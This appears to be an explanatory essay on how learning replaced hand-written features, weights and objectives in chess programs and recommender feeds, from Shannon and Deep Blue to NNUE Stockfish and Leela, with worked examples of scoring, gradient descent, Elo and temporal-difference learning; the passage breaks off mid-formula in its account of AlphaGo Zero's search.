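# From hand-written task breakdowns to learned systems: chess programs, recommender systems and the growth of AI capability

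## What it means to write a task's parts by hand, and what learning replaces

Chess programs and recommender systems, the software that chooses the next video or post for a viewer, both have to pick a good option out of very many. For decades people built them by hand-written decomposition, in which experts split the task into parts, decided how each part should work and wrote those decisions into the program. Systems that learn from data, or from playing against themselves, have since taken over many of those parts, but not all. Which parts are still written by hand matters for any argument from these two cases to the growth of AI capability in general.

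### A chess position

Take the board after White has opened by pushing the king's pawn two squares, the move that players write as 1.e4. A chess program needs some way to say how good this is for White. The Bell Laboratories mathematician Claude Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, proposed an evaluation function, a formula that gives a position a score without looking further ahead:

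score = 200 × kings + 9 × queens + 5 × rooks + 3 × (bishops + knights) + pawns − 0.5 × weak pawns + 0.1 × available moves

Each count is White's number minus Black's, and the king's value is so large that checkmate outweighs everything else. Each item on the list is a feature, a property of the input that the program uses to evaluate it.

After 1.e4 the piece counts cancel and neither side has weak pawns. White would have 30 legal moves if it could move again, and Black has 20, so the score is 0.1 × 10 = +1.0, the value of an extra pawn, which overstates White's advantage. Pushing the same pawn only one square also gives White 30 moves, and so the same score. Most players would prefer 1.e4 because a pawn on e4 contests the centre of the board, but the formula has no term for that until somebody notices the gap and writes one.

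Shannon's appendix has such a term, along with others for advanced knights, rooks on open files, pins and weak pawns near the king. Shannon left the weight of each term to experiment; the 0.5 and the 0.1 were "merely the writer's rough estimate". He also meant the list for the middle game only and wanted different programs for the opening and the ending, so a person also has to decide where each phase begins and ends. IBM's Deep Blue took this approach much further, with more than 8,000 features by 1997, as Campbell, Hoane and Hsu report in *Deep Blue* (2001).

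A score alone is not enough to choose a move. If White's queen captures Black's, the formula puts White nine points ahead, even if Black is about to recapture. Shannon therefore added search, which looks ahead through possible moves and replies. For each of its own moves, the program finds the opponent's most damaging reply, and it then plays the move whose worst outcome is least bad, which is known as the minimax rule. In Shannon's example, White has three moves whose worst outcomes score +1, −7 and −6, so White plays the first. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026) traces the pairing of search with an evaluation function from the 1950s to Deep Blue.

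Minimax needs no chess knowledge, but it takes a lot of computation. With about 30 legal moves in a typical position, looking three moves ahead for each side requires about a billion evaluations. At a microsecond each, which was very optimistic at the time, that takes more than 16 minutes per move. So Shannon added more chess knowledge to the search. One rule extended the calculation until no captures or threats were pending, within a range of two to ten moves. Another ranked the moves worth exploring, with checks and captures at the top. He warned that this screening must not discard moves just because they look bad, since a sacrifice often looks terrible at first.

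Claude Shannon wrote of the chess machine that "the only way to improve its play is by improving the program." He imagined a higher-level program that would change the terms and weights according to the results of games, but thought the methods known at the time were impractical.

### A video feed

A short-video app has no equivalent of counting the pieces on a chessboard, and there is no agreed list of what makes a video good for a particular viewer at a particular moment. YouTube says that in 2008 its recommendations ranked videos by popularity and showed everyone a single "Trending" page, which not many people watched.

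Large services now mostly use multi-stage recommenders to narrow down millions of items. Retrieval fetches plausible candidates, pre-ranking reduces their number, and ranking orders the rest. According to *An End-to-End Multi-objective Ensemble Ranking Framework for Video Recommendation* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Chinese platform Kuaishou, the ranking step on short-video platforms usually has two parts. Learned models first predict the viewer's reactions to each video, such as how long she will watch and whether she will like or share it. A formula, which most companies design by hand, then combines the predictions into a single number.

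Suppose the models predict that a viewer will watch video A for 3 minutes, with a 2% chance of liking it, and video B for 2 minutes, with a 10% chance. If an engineer decides that a like is worth 10 minutes of watching, A scores 3 + 0.2 = 3.2 and B scores 2 + 1.0 = 3.0, so A ranks first. If the engineer raises the value of a like to 20 minutes, the scores become 3.4 and 4.0, and B ranks first, although nothing about the viewer has changed. These numbers are invented, but the scoring structure is real.

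It is hard to see how anyone could pick the right exchange rate, because people show enjoyment in different ways. On Kuaishou, He and colleagues found that viewers tend to show they enjoyed film and television entertainment by watching longer, and music by liking, following and collecting. New users' normalised follow rate was more than twice that of the most active users (0.33 against 0.14). An expert could write separate weights for each group, much as Shannon wanted separate programs for the phases of a chess game, but the number of groups grows quickly.

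### Five things that people can fix in advance

The two examples contain the same five kinds of decision.

| What people may fix by hand | In a chess program | In a recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Input features | Piece counts, doubled pawns, open files | Viewer's age, video's topic, past clicks |
| Boundaries between parts | Evaluation kept apart from search; separate opening, middle-game and ending programs | Retrieval, pre-ranking, ranking, filters |
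| Intermediate goals | Win material, control the centre, shelter the king | Predict clicks, likes and watch time, each as a separate target |
| Search procedure | Minimax; which moves to explore and how deeply | How to look through the catalogue and how many candidates to keep |
| Final objective | Win, draw or loss | Clicks, minutes watched, survey ratings, or a weighted mix |

Learning can replace some of these parts and leave others in place, so calling a whole system "learned" can mislead. The documentation that X (2026) published with the code for its main feed says that the company has "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics". That is a large change in the first row of the table, but much of the decomposition remains. The same documentation describes separate retrieval and ranking stages, ten filters before scoring and two after selection, a rule that lowers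 the score of repeated authors, and a final score that adds up fifteen predicted actions, each multiplied by a weight. Likes raise a post's score, while blocks and reports lower it.

Choosing those weights is a policy decision as much as an engineering one. The company, then still called Twitter, published an earlier version of its code in 2023. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan pointed out in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us* that the code did not include the weights, which the company stored separately because it changed them so often.

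If engineers train each stage of a recommender on its own target, a stage can get better at that target without improving what the viewer finally sees. *Gryphon-v2* (2026) gives this as the reason the whole system is hard to optimise. End-to-end training instead adjusts the whole system on the final objective. Kuaishou's OneRec replaces the usual sequence of retrieval and two rounds of ranking with one model, at 10.6% of the running cost, according to *A Survey on Generative Recommendation* (2025). Tencent has only partly removed the boundaries between parts. It wants a single model to decide the whole list of results, but the ranking model described in *TGR* (2026) still scores each item separately.

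Chess and feeds differ most in the last row of the table. The rules of chess supply the objective, while companies choose a recommender's objective and revise it. YouTube used clicks until it learned, in 2011, that people often clicked on a video and did not really watch it. It added watch time in 2012, and views immediately fell by 20%. Later it decided that some watch time wasn't valuable, so it began to survey viewers for ratings and to count only time spent on videos with four or five stars. Few people answer the surveys, so a learned model predicts everyone else's answers, but people still decided that it should predict four-star ratings.

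### How a system learns a part

Shannon's formula multiplies features by numbers, called parameters, that he set himself, and adds up the results. A neural network also multiplies and adds, but in many layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs, then applies a simple non-linear rule to them, such as replacing negative values with zero. The layers let the network represent combinations that a single sum misses, such as how a bishop's worth depends on where the pawns stand. The intermediate values serve as features that nobody chose or named.

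Training means finding good values for the parameters, and the usual method is gradient descent. The mobility weight in Shannon's formula is enough to show how it works. Suppose that records of strong games put the value of 1.e4 at 0.4 of a pawn, where the formula gives 1.0. The error is 0.6, and its square, 0.36, is the loss: the quantity that training is to lower. The gradient is the rate at which the loss changes as the weight changes, here 2 × 0.6 × 10 = 12. Gradient descent takes a small step in the opposite direction:

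new parameter = old parameter − step size × gradient

With a step size of 0.001, the weight falls from 0.1 to 0.088, the position's score falls to 0.88, and the loss falls to 0.23. For their ranking model, He and colleagues give the same update. In a large network, the computer updates millions or billions of parameters at once, over many examples.

Some programs fall between hand-written and learned. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes the 2016 version of Stockfish, a champion open-source chess program, as a weighted sum of handcrafted features. People chose the features and set their weights partly by hand and partly by automatic tuning.

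Training methods differ in where the examples come from. In supervised learning, each example comes with its answer, such as an expert's score for a chess position or the time a viewer spent on a video. The ranking model in *Deep neural networks for YouTube recommendations* (2016) learned to predict watch time this way. In reinforcement learning, the system isn't given an answer for each decision. It acts, receives a reward, perhaps much later, and adjusts its parameters to make choices that tend to precede high rewards more likely. A chess game gives one reward at the end: +1 for a win, 0 for a draw, or −1 for a loss. The system therefore needs many games to learn which of forty moves deserved the credit.

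Self-play removes the need for human games as well. The program plays both sides, learns from the results and plays again with its new parameters, so its opponent improves as fast as it does. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, learned this way, starting from random play, although its designers still gave it the rules, a grid representation of the board and a general search procedure.

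Recommenders have no real equivalent to the rules of chess. A computer can use those rules to determine who won, easily and as often as anyone likes, but only a viewer can show whether a video pleased her. The record of viewers' reactions is also skewed, because it covers only videos that the existing system showed them. For He and colleagues, this exposure bias is a problem for training, and they partly work around it by using other models' predictions for the videos that viewers never saw.

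### Elo ratings

Games have a further convenience, a common measure of strength. On the Elo scale, the gap between two players predicts their average score, with a win counting 1 and a draw one half. For a player rated d points above an opponent,

expected score = 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400))

A rating gap of 250 points gives the favourite an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−0.625)), or about 0.81. The international chess federation (FIDE) uses fixed tables for its official ratings, and these also give 0.81 for gaps of 246 to 256 points (FIDE, 2023). FIDE's *Some comments on the Rating system* calls the formula a close approximation to the tables. For an established player above 2400, the rating change per game is 10 × (actual score − expected score), so a favourite at that level would gain 1.9 points for a win and lose 8.1 for a defeat in this example.

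Only differences between ratings are meaningful, and a rating from a pool of computer programs does not translate directly into one from a pool of humans. Draws also narrow these differences. A program that wins 20 games out of 100 and draws the other 80 scores 0.60, which corresponds to a gap of only 72 points, even though it never lost. Silver and colleagues note that frequent draws compress the scale in high-level chess, which makes a steady advance there look smaller than a similar one in Go.

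### Three claims about the change

Accounts of the move from hand-written to learned systems usually bundle together three claims:

1. Learned parts outperform the hand-written parts that they replace.
2. After the replacement, capability grows with computation and data more than with expert effort.
3. This growth is more predictable than progress by hand was. (Some people argue that it is less predictable.)

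They are separate claims, and somebody could accept the first and reject both of the others.

Historical records show that learned parts displaced hand-written ones, but seldom why. Deep Blue lost to the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1996 and beat him in 1997, but its builders had redesigned the evaluation function and more than doubled the number of chess chips in between, so the result doesn't show how much each change contributed. An ablation measures the effect of one part of a system by removing or swapping it, but the finding applies only to that system. An A/B test, which randomly assigns live users to two versions of a service, can do the same for a recommender, within the limits of what the company measures. Kuaishou credits its learned replacement for the hand-made ranking formula with a 1.39% increase in time spent in the app, which is not a direct measure of satisfaction. Benchmarks,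 which are fixed sets of test tasks, are cheaper and easier to repeat, but can be misleading. He et al. repeatedly saw models improve on stored data for both watch time and interactions such as likes, then raise watch time but lower interactions once real viewers used them.

Rich Sutton's essay "The Bitter Lesson" is the best-known statement of the claim about computation and data. Supporting that claim requires measurements across a range of scales. A scaling law is a formula fitted to such measurements that relates performance to a system's size, data or computation. It describes the measured range and may not hold beyond it. We can use theory to judge when extrapolating is reasonable, provided the theory's assumptions hold for the system.

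Predictability is the hardest of the three to define because people mean two things by it. One is whether anyone can forecast how capable systems will be in two years, which can be tested by comparing old forecasts with later events. The other is whether designers know what a particular system will do. Shannon noted that the author of a chess program could in principle calculate its move in any position, even if doing so would take far too long in practice. An outsider can learn much less about a learned system's behaviour by reading its program. Gregor Wiedemann, quoted in the Leibniz Institute for Media Research's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, judged X's newer code less transparent than it first appears, because earlier versions showed some of the platform's preferences directly, whereas a trained model now controls the selection. A single well-documented failure proves that designers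 can be surprised by what a system does, but estimating how often this happens requires many more cases. Systems can also be predictable in the first sense but not the second, since average performance can follow a smooth curve while individual systems behave in ways nobody expected.

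## The record in chess, from Deep Blue to today's Stockfish

Deep Blue and the current version of Stockfish both search through moves and replies and score the positions where the search stops. In the 29 years between them, learning replaced hand-written rules for nearly all of the scoring. It replaced much less of the search, where programmers still write most of the rules.

### Alpha-beta search

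Plain minimax scores the position at the end of every line. Alpha-beta pruning reaches the same choice but skips positions that cannot affect it.

Suppose White can play A, B or C, and Black has three replies to each. The program starts with A and scores the replies at +3, +5 and +4. Black would pick the first, so A is worth +3 to White. Then the program tries B, and the first reply scores +1. Black can now hold White to +1 or less, which is already worse than A, so the program drops B without looking at the other two replies. After C, the first reply scores +6, which settles nothing, but the second scores +2, and the program drops C as well. It has scored six positions instead of nine and it plays A, exactly as full minimax would. ("Alpha" is the score that White can already guarantee, here +3, and "beta" is the equivalent limit for Black.)

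Alpha-beta pruning avoids far more evaluations in deeper trees, but how many depends on the order in which the program tries moves. Plain minimax needs about a billion evaluations to look three moves ahead for each side, while a pruning program that always tried the best move first would need only about 54,000. No program knows the best move in advance, so programmers write rules for guessing it, such as trying captures early. These rules are also chess knowledge, held outside the evaluation function.

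### Deep Blue

Deep Blue grew out of a project that Feng-hsiung Hsu started alone as a student at Carnegie Mellon University in 1985. The 1997 machine was an IBM supercomputer with 30 nodes and 480 chess chips, 16 per node. In *Designing a Single Chip Chess Grandmaster While Knowing Nothing About Chess*, Hsu put its sustained speed at about 200 million positions per second, roughly a fifth of the chips' theoretical maximum. The supercomputer's ordinary processors searched the first part of each line of play, then passed the resulting positions to the chips, which searched the last few moves.

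Each chip evaluated a position in two stages. A fast stage computed the biggest terms, such as material, in one clock cycle. If that score was close enough to matter, a slow stage scanned the board one column at a time, which took eight cycles plus three to finish. Every new term slows the search in ordinary software, but many terms could share the same few cycles on the chip, so the team could include a lot of chess knowledge.

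According to Campbell and colleagues, Deep Blue's chip recognised roughly 8,000 patterns, from a particular piece on a particular square to complicated arrangements of several pieces, and the team could set 8,150 parameters. Some values changed during the search as pieces left the board. For example, an exposed king matters less once the queens are gone. The team chose most of the patterns and their values by hand.

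The search also contained hand-written judgement. Some rules made the program search a line more deeply when a player had only one good reply, because a long combination is often a chain of forced moves that a fixed-depth search would cut off partway. Joel Benjamin and three other grandmasters compiled an opening book of about 4,000 positions by hand. For openings outside the book, the program favoured moves that had done well in a database of 700,000 games. It also stored solutions for endgames with five or fewer pieces.

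Campbell and colleagues use the placing of rooks on files as an example of a single part of the evaluation function. A file is one of the board's eight columns, and chess books tell players to put rooks on open files, where no pawn blocks them. Shannon proposed a bonus for this in 1950, but the bonus on its own can make a program open a file too early. Suppose White has a rook behind a pawn on a4, and the pawn can capture on b5 at any time. The program earns the bonus only when the file is open, so it tends to capture immediately. A strong player often delays the capture, brings the other rook to the same file, and opens it when Black is least able to fight for it.

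The 1997 chips therefore gave partial credit to a rook behind a pawn that could open the file by capturing. Suppose, using invented values, that a rook on an open file gets 0.4 of a pawn and a rook behind such a pawn gets 0.3. Capturing at once raises the first rook's credit from 0.3 to 0.4, a gain of 0.1. Moving the second rook behind the pawn gains 0.3, so the new term favors making that move before capturing. Without the term, capturing would gain 0.4 and moving the second rook would gain nothing.

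In the second game of the 1997 match, Deep Blue had its pawn on a4, placed both rooks behind it by move 25, and captured on b5 only at move 36. Kasparov resigned nine moves later. One game isn't enough to tell how much that term contributed, but it was meant to produce this behaviour. Someone had to notice the bad habit, work out what a strong player sees in such positions, and build the answer into circuitry. The evaluation function had thousands of other patterns.

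### Search or chess knowledge?

Sutton's "The Bitter Lesson" treats the 1997 match as a victory for "massive, deep search" over methods that relied on human understanding of chess. There is good evidence for this reading, starting well before Deep Blue. In 1980 Belle, a fast machine from Bell Laboratories, convincingly beat Chaos in a playoff for the computer world championship. Chaos was one of the last strong programs that tried to search only sensible-looking moves, as people do. Marsland's *Computer Chess and Search* (1991) calls Belle's win perhaps the best evidence yet that deeper search more than makes up for missing knowledge. Cray Blitz, the next champion, had also begun as a selective program, but the time it saved by discarding moves often wasn't worth the risk.

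Deep Blue's builders started from much the same view. Hsu (1999) recalled in *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* wanting to see what would happen if somebody made a machine like Belle a thousand times faster.

The Deep Blue team later shifted its emphasis from speed toward evaluation. Its earlier machine, Deep Thought, could play at grandmaster level in tournaments but not in matches, where a human opponent has several games to find a weakness and keep exploiting it. Hsu argued that speed alone might not be enough against that, so the design called for every evaluation term in the chess books, plus a term for every known weakness of chess computers. Campbell and colleagues report that after losing to Kasparov in 1996, the team considered the search acceptable and spent most of the time before the rematch on the evaluation function. The number of features rose from about 6,400 to more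 than 8,000.

That shows what the people who knew the machine best thought its problem was. It doesn't prove them right, because the extra chips may also have helped, and a six-game match that ended 3.5–2.5 could hardly have settled the question anyway.

Outsiders have divided the credit differently. In *A Self-Learning Evolutionary Chess Program*, Fogel, Hays and colleagues attribute the steady progress of chess programs mostly to faster hardware and straightforward software optimisation. In *A Gamut of Games*, Schaeffer (2001) attributes the progress of game programs in general to hardware, new algorithms and a better understanding of the problems.

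The disagreement arises partly because people compare Deep Blue with different things. Compared with Chaos, Deep Blue is clearly a victory for search, since it beat the world champion without choosing its candidate moves the way a person would. But Deep Blue also had an unusually large amount of hand-written evaluation, so it is poor evidence that such evaluation was useless. Sutton's argument depends on the later history, in which programs dropped hand-written evaluation and got better.

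### Learning the weights, then the features

The weights were the easiest part to automate. Deep Thought already had a program in 1988 that adjusted the parameters of its evaluation function to fit some 868 grandmaster games, according to *DT eval tune*, the notes that accompany its code. The Deep Blue team also used automatic analysis to find terms whose best values kept changing. They took this as a sign that a term needed more context, and reworked terms such as rooks on files.

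KnightCap learned from its own games how to weight features that people had written. Jonathan Baxter, Andrew Tridgell and Lex Weaver described it in a 1998 paper named after the program. Suppose KnightCap scores a position at +0.5 and, two moves later, its score is −1.0. The earlier score was probably too high, so the learning rule lowers the weights that produced it. The rule applies the correction to the position at the end of the line of play that the search expected, because the score came from that position. KnightCap started with sensible values for the pieces and zero for everything else. After 308 games in three days on an internet chess server, its rating there had risen from 1650 to 2150. Baxter, Tridgell and Weaver thought a main reason for this success was that it played varied opponents online rather than only itself.

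In 2015 Matthew Lai went further with Giraffe, the subject of his master's thesis at Imperial College London. Its neural network took 363 inputs describing where the pieces stood, how far the long-range pieces could move and what attacked each square. The network had to learn concepts such as weak pawns and exposed kings through self-play, because it had no hand-written terms for them. Giraffe played at about the level of an International Master, the title below grandmaster, on an ordinary computer. This was remarkable for a learned evaluation but far below the best programs. The network took much longer to evaluate a position than a hand-written formula did, so Giraffe searched fewer positions in the same time.

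The hand-written approach was also still improving. Since 2013 Stockfish's developers have tested proposed changes on Fishtest, a system in which volunteers' computers play tens of thousands of games between the new version and the old one. Stockfish gained about 120 Elo points in the first year of this testing. People thought of the evaluation terms, and automated testing determined which ones stayed. The developers measured Stockfish 11, the last release with a purely hand-written evaluation, as 150 Elo points stronger than the version that had lost to AlphaZero.

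### Leela Chess Zero

Leela Chess Zero began in January 2018 as a volunteer effort to reproduce AlphaZero. Gary Linscott, a Stockfish developer, led the early work. Volunteers' computers generated the self-play games, and a central server trained the network on them. The network scores positions and suggests which moves to examine, so learning also guides the search. Leela evaluates far fewer positions per second than Stockfish and runs best on graphics processors.

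Leela Chess Zero first entered the Top Chess Engine Championship, the main competition for chess programs, in April 2018. It started in the lowest division, where it lost 25 of its 28 games, drew two and won one because its opponent crashed. Less than a year later it reached the 100-game final, which it lost to Stockfish by a single point.

| Final | Stockfish's evaluation | Stockfish | Leela |
|---|---|---|---|
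| Season 14, 2018–19 | Hand-written | 50.5 | 49.5 |
| Season 15, 2019 | Hand-written | 46.5 | 53.5 |
| Season 17, 2020 | Hand-written | 47.5 | 52.5 |
| Season 18, 2020 | Hand-written | 53.5 | 46.5 |
| Season 19, 2020 | Mostly a network | 54.5 | 45.5 |
| Season 28, 2025 | Networks only | 57.5 | 42.5 |

The early finals were closer than the list of champions suggests. If the games were independent, chance would typically move the score of such a match by two or three points in either direction. None of the first four results is far outside what two equal programs might produce. So in about a year a learned program had caught up with the best hand-written evaluation, but it was not clearly stronger. In July 2020, Stockfish won the last final it played with its hand-written evaluation.

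Stockfish has won every final since then. Counting that one, it has won twelve in a row, ten of them against Leela. In the 2026 final it beat Reckless, another program that combines a small network with alpha-beta search. Leela came third, but it remains close in shorter events and lost the November 2026 cup final by only 12.5–11.5.

### A small network from shogi

Stockfish stayed ahead by using a learned evaluation too, though a very different one from Leela's. In 2018 the Japanese programmer Yu Nasu invented the efficiently updatable neural network, or NNUE, for shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. Hisayori Noda, who goes by Nodchip, put one into Stockfish in 2019 as a proof of concept. *Stockfish NNUE*, a history of that project, reports that the shogi programmer Motohiro Isozaki had predicted a gain of around 100 points almost a year before the port became public.

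Few chess programmers paid attention to NNUE at first. According to *Evolution of a Chess Fish*, the Stockfish developers knew about it for a year but assumed that a method from shogi wasn't worth trying. The first hybrid of Stockfish and NNUE was slightly weaker than ordinary Stockfish, but it was close enough that other people started working on it.

NNUE solves the problem that had limited Giraffe, the time it takes to run a network at every position. In the first version that Stockfish adopted, each input is a yes-or-no fact about a king and one other piece, such as "White's king is on g1 and a White knight is on f3". There are 41,024 possible inputs from each side's point of view, but at most 30 can be true at once, because the board never has more than 30 pieces besides the kings. The first layer keeps 256 running sums for each side. Each sum adds one weight for every input that is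 currently true.

Now the knight moves from f3 to e5. One input stops being true and another becomes true, and everything else stays as it was. Suppose one of the sums stood at 12, and that its weights for the two squares are 4 and 7. The new sum is

12 − 4 + 7 = 15

The program does the same for the other sums, with one subtraction and one addition each, instead of adding up as many as 30 weights again. A capture needs one more subtraction, for the piece that disappears. A king move takes the most work, because every input from that side's point of view includes the king's square, so the program has to recompute all of that side's sums. The later layers are small enough to run in full each time. Since alpha-beta search mostly steps between positions one move apart, the shortcut nearly always works, and an ordinary processor is fast enough.

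Stockfish searches only about half as many positions per second with the neural network as it did with the hand-written formula, but the network's more accurate evaluations outweighed the lost speed. In August 2020 the developers compared the two evaluations inside the same program. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* reports that in 60,000 fast games, the network version won 24,193, lost 8,543 and drew the rest, a score of 63% or a gain of about 93 Elo points. In 40,000 games with twice the time and eight processor threads, the gain was 89 points.

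These matches are much better evidence than the championship finals because both sides used the same search and hardware, and with so many games the margin of error was about two points. In the finals, Stockfish's lead over Leela grew only from 53.5–46.5 to 54.5–45.5 after the change, or from about 24 Elo points to 31. Chance could explain much of the difference between this gain and the larger one in the matches. Leela was also improving, and gains against an older version of the same program often shrink against other opponents.

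Stockfish's first neural networks, adopted in 2020, learned from the hand-written evaluation they replaced. The developers trained them on millions of positions that Stockfish had scored with that evaluation after a search of moderate depth. The networks learned to estimate those scores from the position alone, without searching ahead. Nobody had to write the networks' own terms, but their training still relied on the expert knowledge in the old evaluation.

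### Stockfish since 2020

Stockfish 12 was the first release with NNUE. The Stockfish team reported that, against Stockfish 11, the new version won at least ten times as many game pairs as it lost. A pair is two games from the same opening with colours reversed. Doggers, in *Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger*, put the difference at about 130 Elo points. That is more than the 90 points from the evaluation tests, but the developers had also retuned the rest of the program around the network.

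| Release | How it scores positions | Gain over the previous major release, in Elo |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish 11 | Hand-written terms | 50 |
| Stockfish 12 | A network, and hand-written terms in some positions | About 130 |
| Stockfish 16.1 | Two networks | Up to 27 |
| Stockfish 18 | Networks with added threat inputs | Up to 46 (over Stockfish 17, not the interim 17.1) |
| Stockfish 19 | One network, with fewer threat inputs and new pawn-pair inputs | Up to 44 |

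The gains are not strictly comparable, because the developers changed their test openings over time and the "up to" figures apply only to the most favourable conditions.

Stockfish kept the old evaluation for almost three years after people stopped improving it in 2020. The developers had hoped that it might suggest new inputs for the network or improvements to the search, but according to Stockfish's *Remove classical evaluation*, this "did not materialize". By the time it was removed, it made up about a quarter of the code and did little except score nearly decided positions, where its speed was useful. It was also about 250 points weaker than the network, but that gap is a poor guide to how strong hand-written evaluation could have become, because the networks kept improving every year after work on it stopped.

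Sources differ on when Stockfish dropped its hand-written evaluation. The Chessprogramming Wiki dates the removal to Stockfish 16, released on 30 June 2023. But the developers removed the code from the development version on 11 July, a date Soszynski gave in *Stockfish removes classical evaluation*, a forum thread from the time. Stockfish 16.1 was the first release without the code, and its announcement lists the removal. That release also added a second, smaller network for easily decided positions, which the hand-written evaluation had handled before.

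Stockfish 18 brought back human choices in another form. Its developers added "threat inputs", which directly encode which pieces are under attack. The network could in principle have computed this from the positions of the pieces, but a small network that must run hundreds of millions of times per second has little capacity to spare. Training still determined how much each threat was worth. The project called it a massive community effort, which suggests that expert work on features continues.

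These inputs were only one source of the gain of up to 46 points. According to the Stockfish announcement, version 18 also had a heavily refined search, including a technique that adjusts the network's scores during the search using patterns the search has found. The release also included hardware optimisations and a new training process that allowed training on more than 100 billion positions evaluated by Leela.

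Stockfish (2026), the September announcement of version 19, reports that the developers removed redundant threat inputs, added inputs for pairs of pawns and retired the second network. They trained the remaining network on hundreds of billions of positions, all rescored by a strong Leela network. Leela seldom wins the main championship now, but its scores help train Stockfish, which does. Stockfish's evaluation, once based on hand-written terms, now comes largely from a line of networks that began with self-play.

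### Why the causes are hard to separate

The chess record is unusually good for a historical record, because most of the programs are open, their games are public, and people can run old versions against new ones. It shows that learned evaluation replaced hand-written evaluation in the strongest program, and that the hand-written terms did not come back. It also shows that a program can drop its hand-written evaluation and still use many hand-written rules in its search. The record is much less useful for dividing credit among hardware, data and method, because they rarely changed one at a time.

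In the finals between Stockfish and Leela, Stockfish ran on ordinary processors and Leela on graphics processors, and there is no neutral way to equate the two. For Season 17, the organisers doubled the processor cores from 44 to 88 and upgraded the graphics hardware to four high-end cards. A different allocation might have produced a different champion.

Expert effort is just as hard to separate from computation. By November 2026 Fishtest had used more than 20,900 years of processor time to play over 10 billion games. Every game tested an idea that someone thought worth trying, including many changes to the networks. Both sides of the debate over Sutton's view can therefore cite Fishtest, supporters for the computation it used and sceptics for the people who kept proposing changes.

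Even the 2020 comparison, where only the evaluation changed, only partly explains the 90-point gain. The hand-written formula came from years of human work and testing. The network that replaced it depended on a training method, millions of scored positions and the computer time needed to score them, and the gain came from all of these together. Measuring how much each contributed would require training the same network on less data, or on less accurate scores, and playing the matches again.

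## How a program learns a game by playing itself

Leela's volunteers took their training method from AlphaZero, but by then programs had been improving through self-play for about sixty years. The early ones learned only how much weight to give to features that people had written. Later ones also learned the features, then which moves to search first, and eventually a model to use in place of the game's rules during the search.

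### Samuel's checkers program

In the 1950s Arthur Samuel of IBM wrote a program that played checkers much as Shannon had proposed for chess, with a short search and a weighted sum of features. Samuel (1959), in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, reported that a computer could learn to play better than the person who programmed it after only 8 to 10 hours of playing time.

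Samuel wrote 38 terms that might be relevant to good play, and the program used 16 of them at a time. It had to learn which ones to use, how much weight to give each, and whether a term should count for or against a position. It learned by comparing its score for a position with the result of a search several moves deep, made on its next turn. If the search gave a higher score, the program shifted weight toward the terms that had favoured it in the earlier position and away from those that had counted against it. It eventually moved a term that did little to predict these corrections to the bottom of a reserve list and replaced it with another.

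For self-play, Samuel split the program into two players, Alpha and Beta. Alpha adjusted its weights after every move, while Beta kept the same weights for a whole game. If Alpha won, Beta received Alpha's weights. After three losses, the program set Alpha's largest weight to zero, a crude way to move it away from weights that weren't working. Learning was erratic in the first series of 28 games, but by the end the people who tried the program called it "a better-than-average player".

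Samuel set the value of a piece advantage by hand because the program needed at least one reliable indicator of who was winning. He noted that if he had reversed this value, the program would have learned to play better and better "give-away" checkers, in which players try to lose their pieces. He also wanted the program to invent its own terms but found no satisfactory way to make it do so.

### TD-Gammon

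Gerald Tesauro's TD-Gammon replaced most of Samuel's list with a neural network. Tesauro (1995), in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, describes how the network learned to evaluate backgammon positions from games against itself. The method, temporal-difference learning, moves each estimate toward the one that follows it, and moves the last estimate toward the actual result. KnightCap later used a version of the same rule for chess. In full, the rule is

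weight change = α × (next estimate − current estimate) × sum of (λ^age × gradient)

Here α is the step size, and the gradient is of the estimate, not of a loss. The sum runs over all positions so far, and "age" is how many moves ago each one occurred. The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much of a correction reaches the earlier positions.

Suppose an evaluation has a single weight, 0.04, and estimates White's chance of winning as 0.5 plus that weight for every Black checker White has sent back to the start. Position A has one such checker and scores 0.54, and the next position, B, has two and scores 0.58. With α = 0.01, the weight rises by α times the difference in score times the number of such checkers in A, which is 0.01 × 0.04 × 1 = 0.0004, to 0.0404.

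Now suppose White wins right after B. With the new weight B scores 0.581, and the result is 1, so the error is 0.419. With λ = 0.7 the weight rises by

0.01 × 0.419 × (0.7 × 1 + 2) = 0.0113

to 0.0517. The 2 is B's gradient, and the 0.7 × 1 is A's, which λ has reduced because A came a move earlier. A now scores 0.55 and B 0.60. Nobody has told the program that sending checkers back is a good idea, but one win has moved it a little in that direction.

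TD-Gammon started with random weights, so its first moves were random, and its first games could last thousands of moves instead of the usual 50 or 60. In the first experiments, the input was just the number of checkers at each location. After 200,000 games, the best of these networks played at a strong intermediate level, about as well as Tesauro's earlier program, Neurogammon, which had learned from expert games and used hand-written features.

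For the versions that challenged the world's best players, Tesauro added Neurogammon's expert features to the input, and later a shallow search. These versions used a formula from the 1970s for decisions about doubling the stakes. Version 1.0 lost 13 points over 51 games against top players in 1991. Version 2.1 lost to the former world champion Bill Robertie by a single point over 40 games. So TD-Gammon is good evidence that a network could find useful features on its own, and also that expert features still added a lot in the early 1990s.

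Tesauro suspected that backgammon suited this method unusually well. The dice force the program into varied positions, and because the pieces mostly move forward, even random play eventually produces a winner. In a game without dice, a program might reach only a narrow range of positions and settle on a terrible strategy that happens to work when it plays itself. Researchers had already encountered this problem in checkers and Go.

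### AlphaGo Zero's search

DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016 after learning partly from human games. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, used none. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe a training loop with four steps:

1. Search each position with the help of the current network, and turn the results into improved move probabilities, called π.
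2. Choose a move using π, and continue in this way for both sides until the game ends with a result, z.
3. Train the network to predict π and z from the position alone.
4. Play new games with the updated network.

The network has two outputs. One is p, a probability for each possible move, and the other is v, an estimate of the result for the player whose turn it is, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. The search, called Monte Carlo tree search, runs a large number of simulations. Each starts at the current position, follows moves and replies until it reaches a position that is new to the search, evaluates that position with the network, and adds the value to the average of every move along the way. At each step it follows the move with the highest Q + U, where

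Q = average value found so far through this move

U = k × P × √(visits to all moves here) / (1 + visits to this move)

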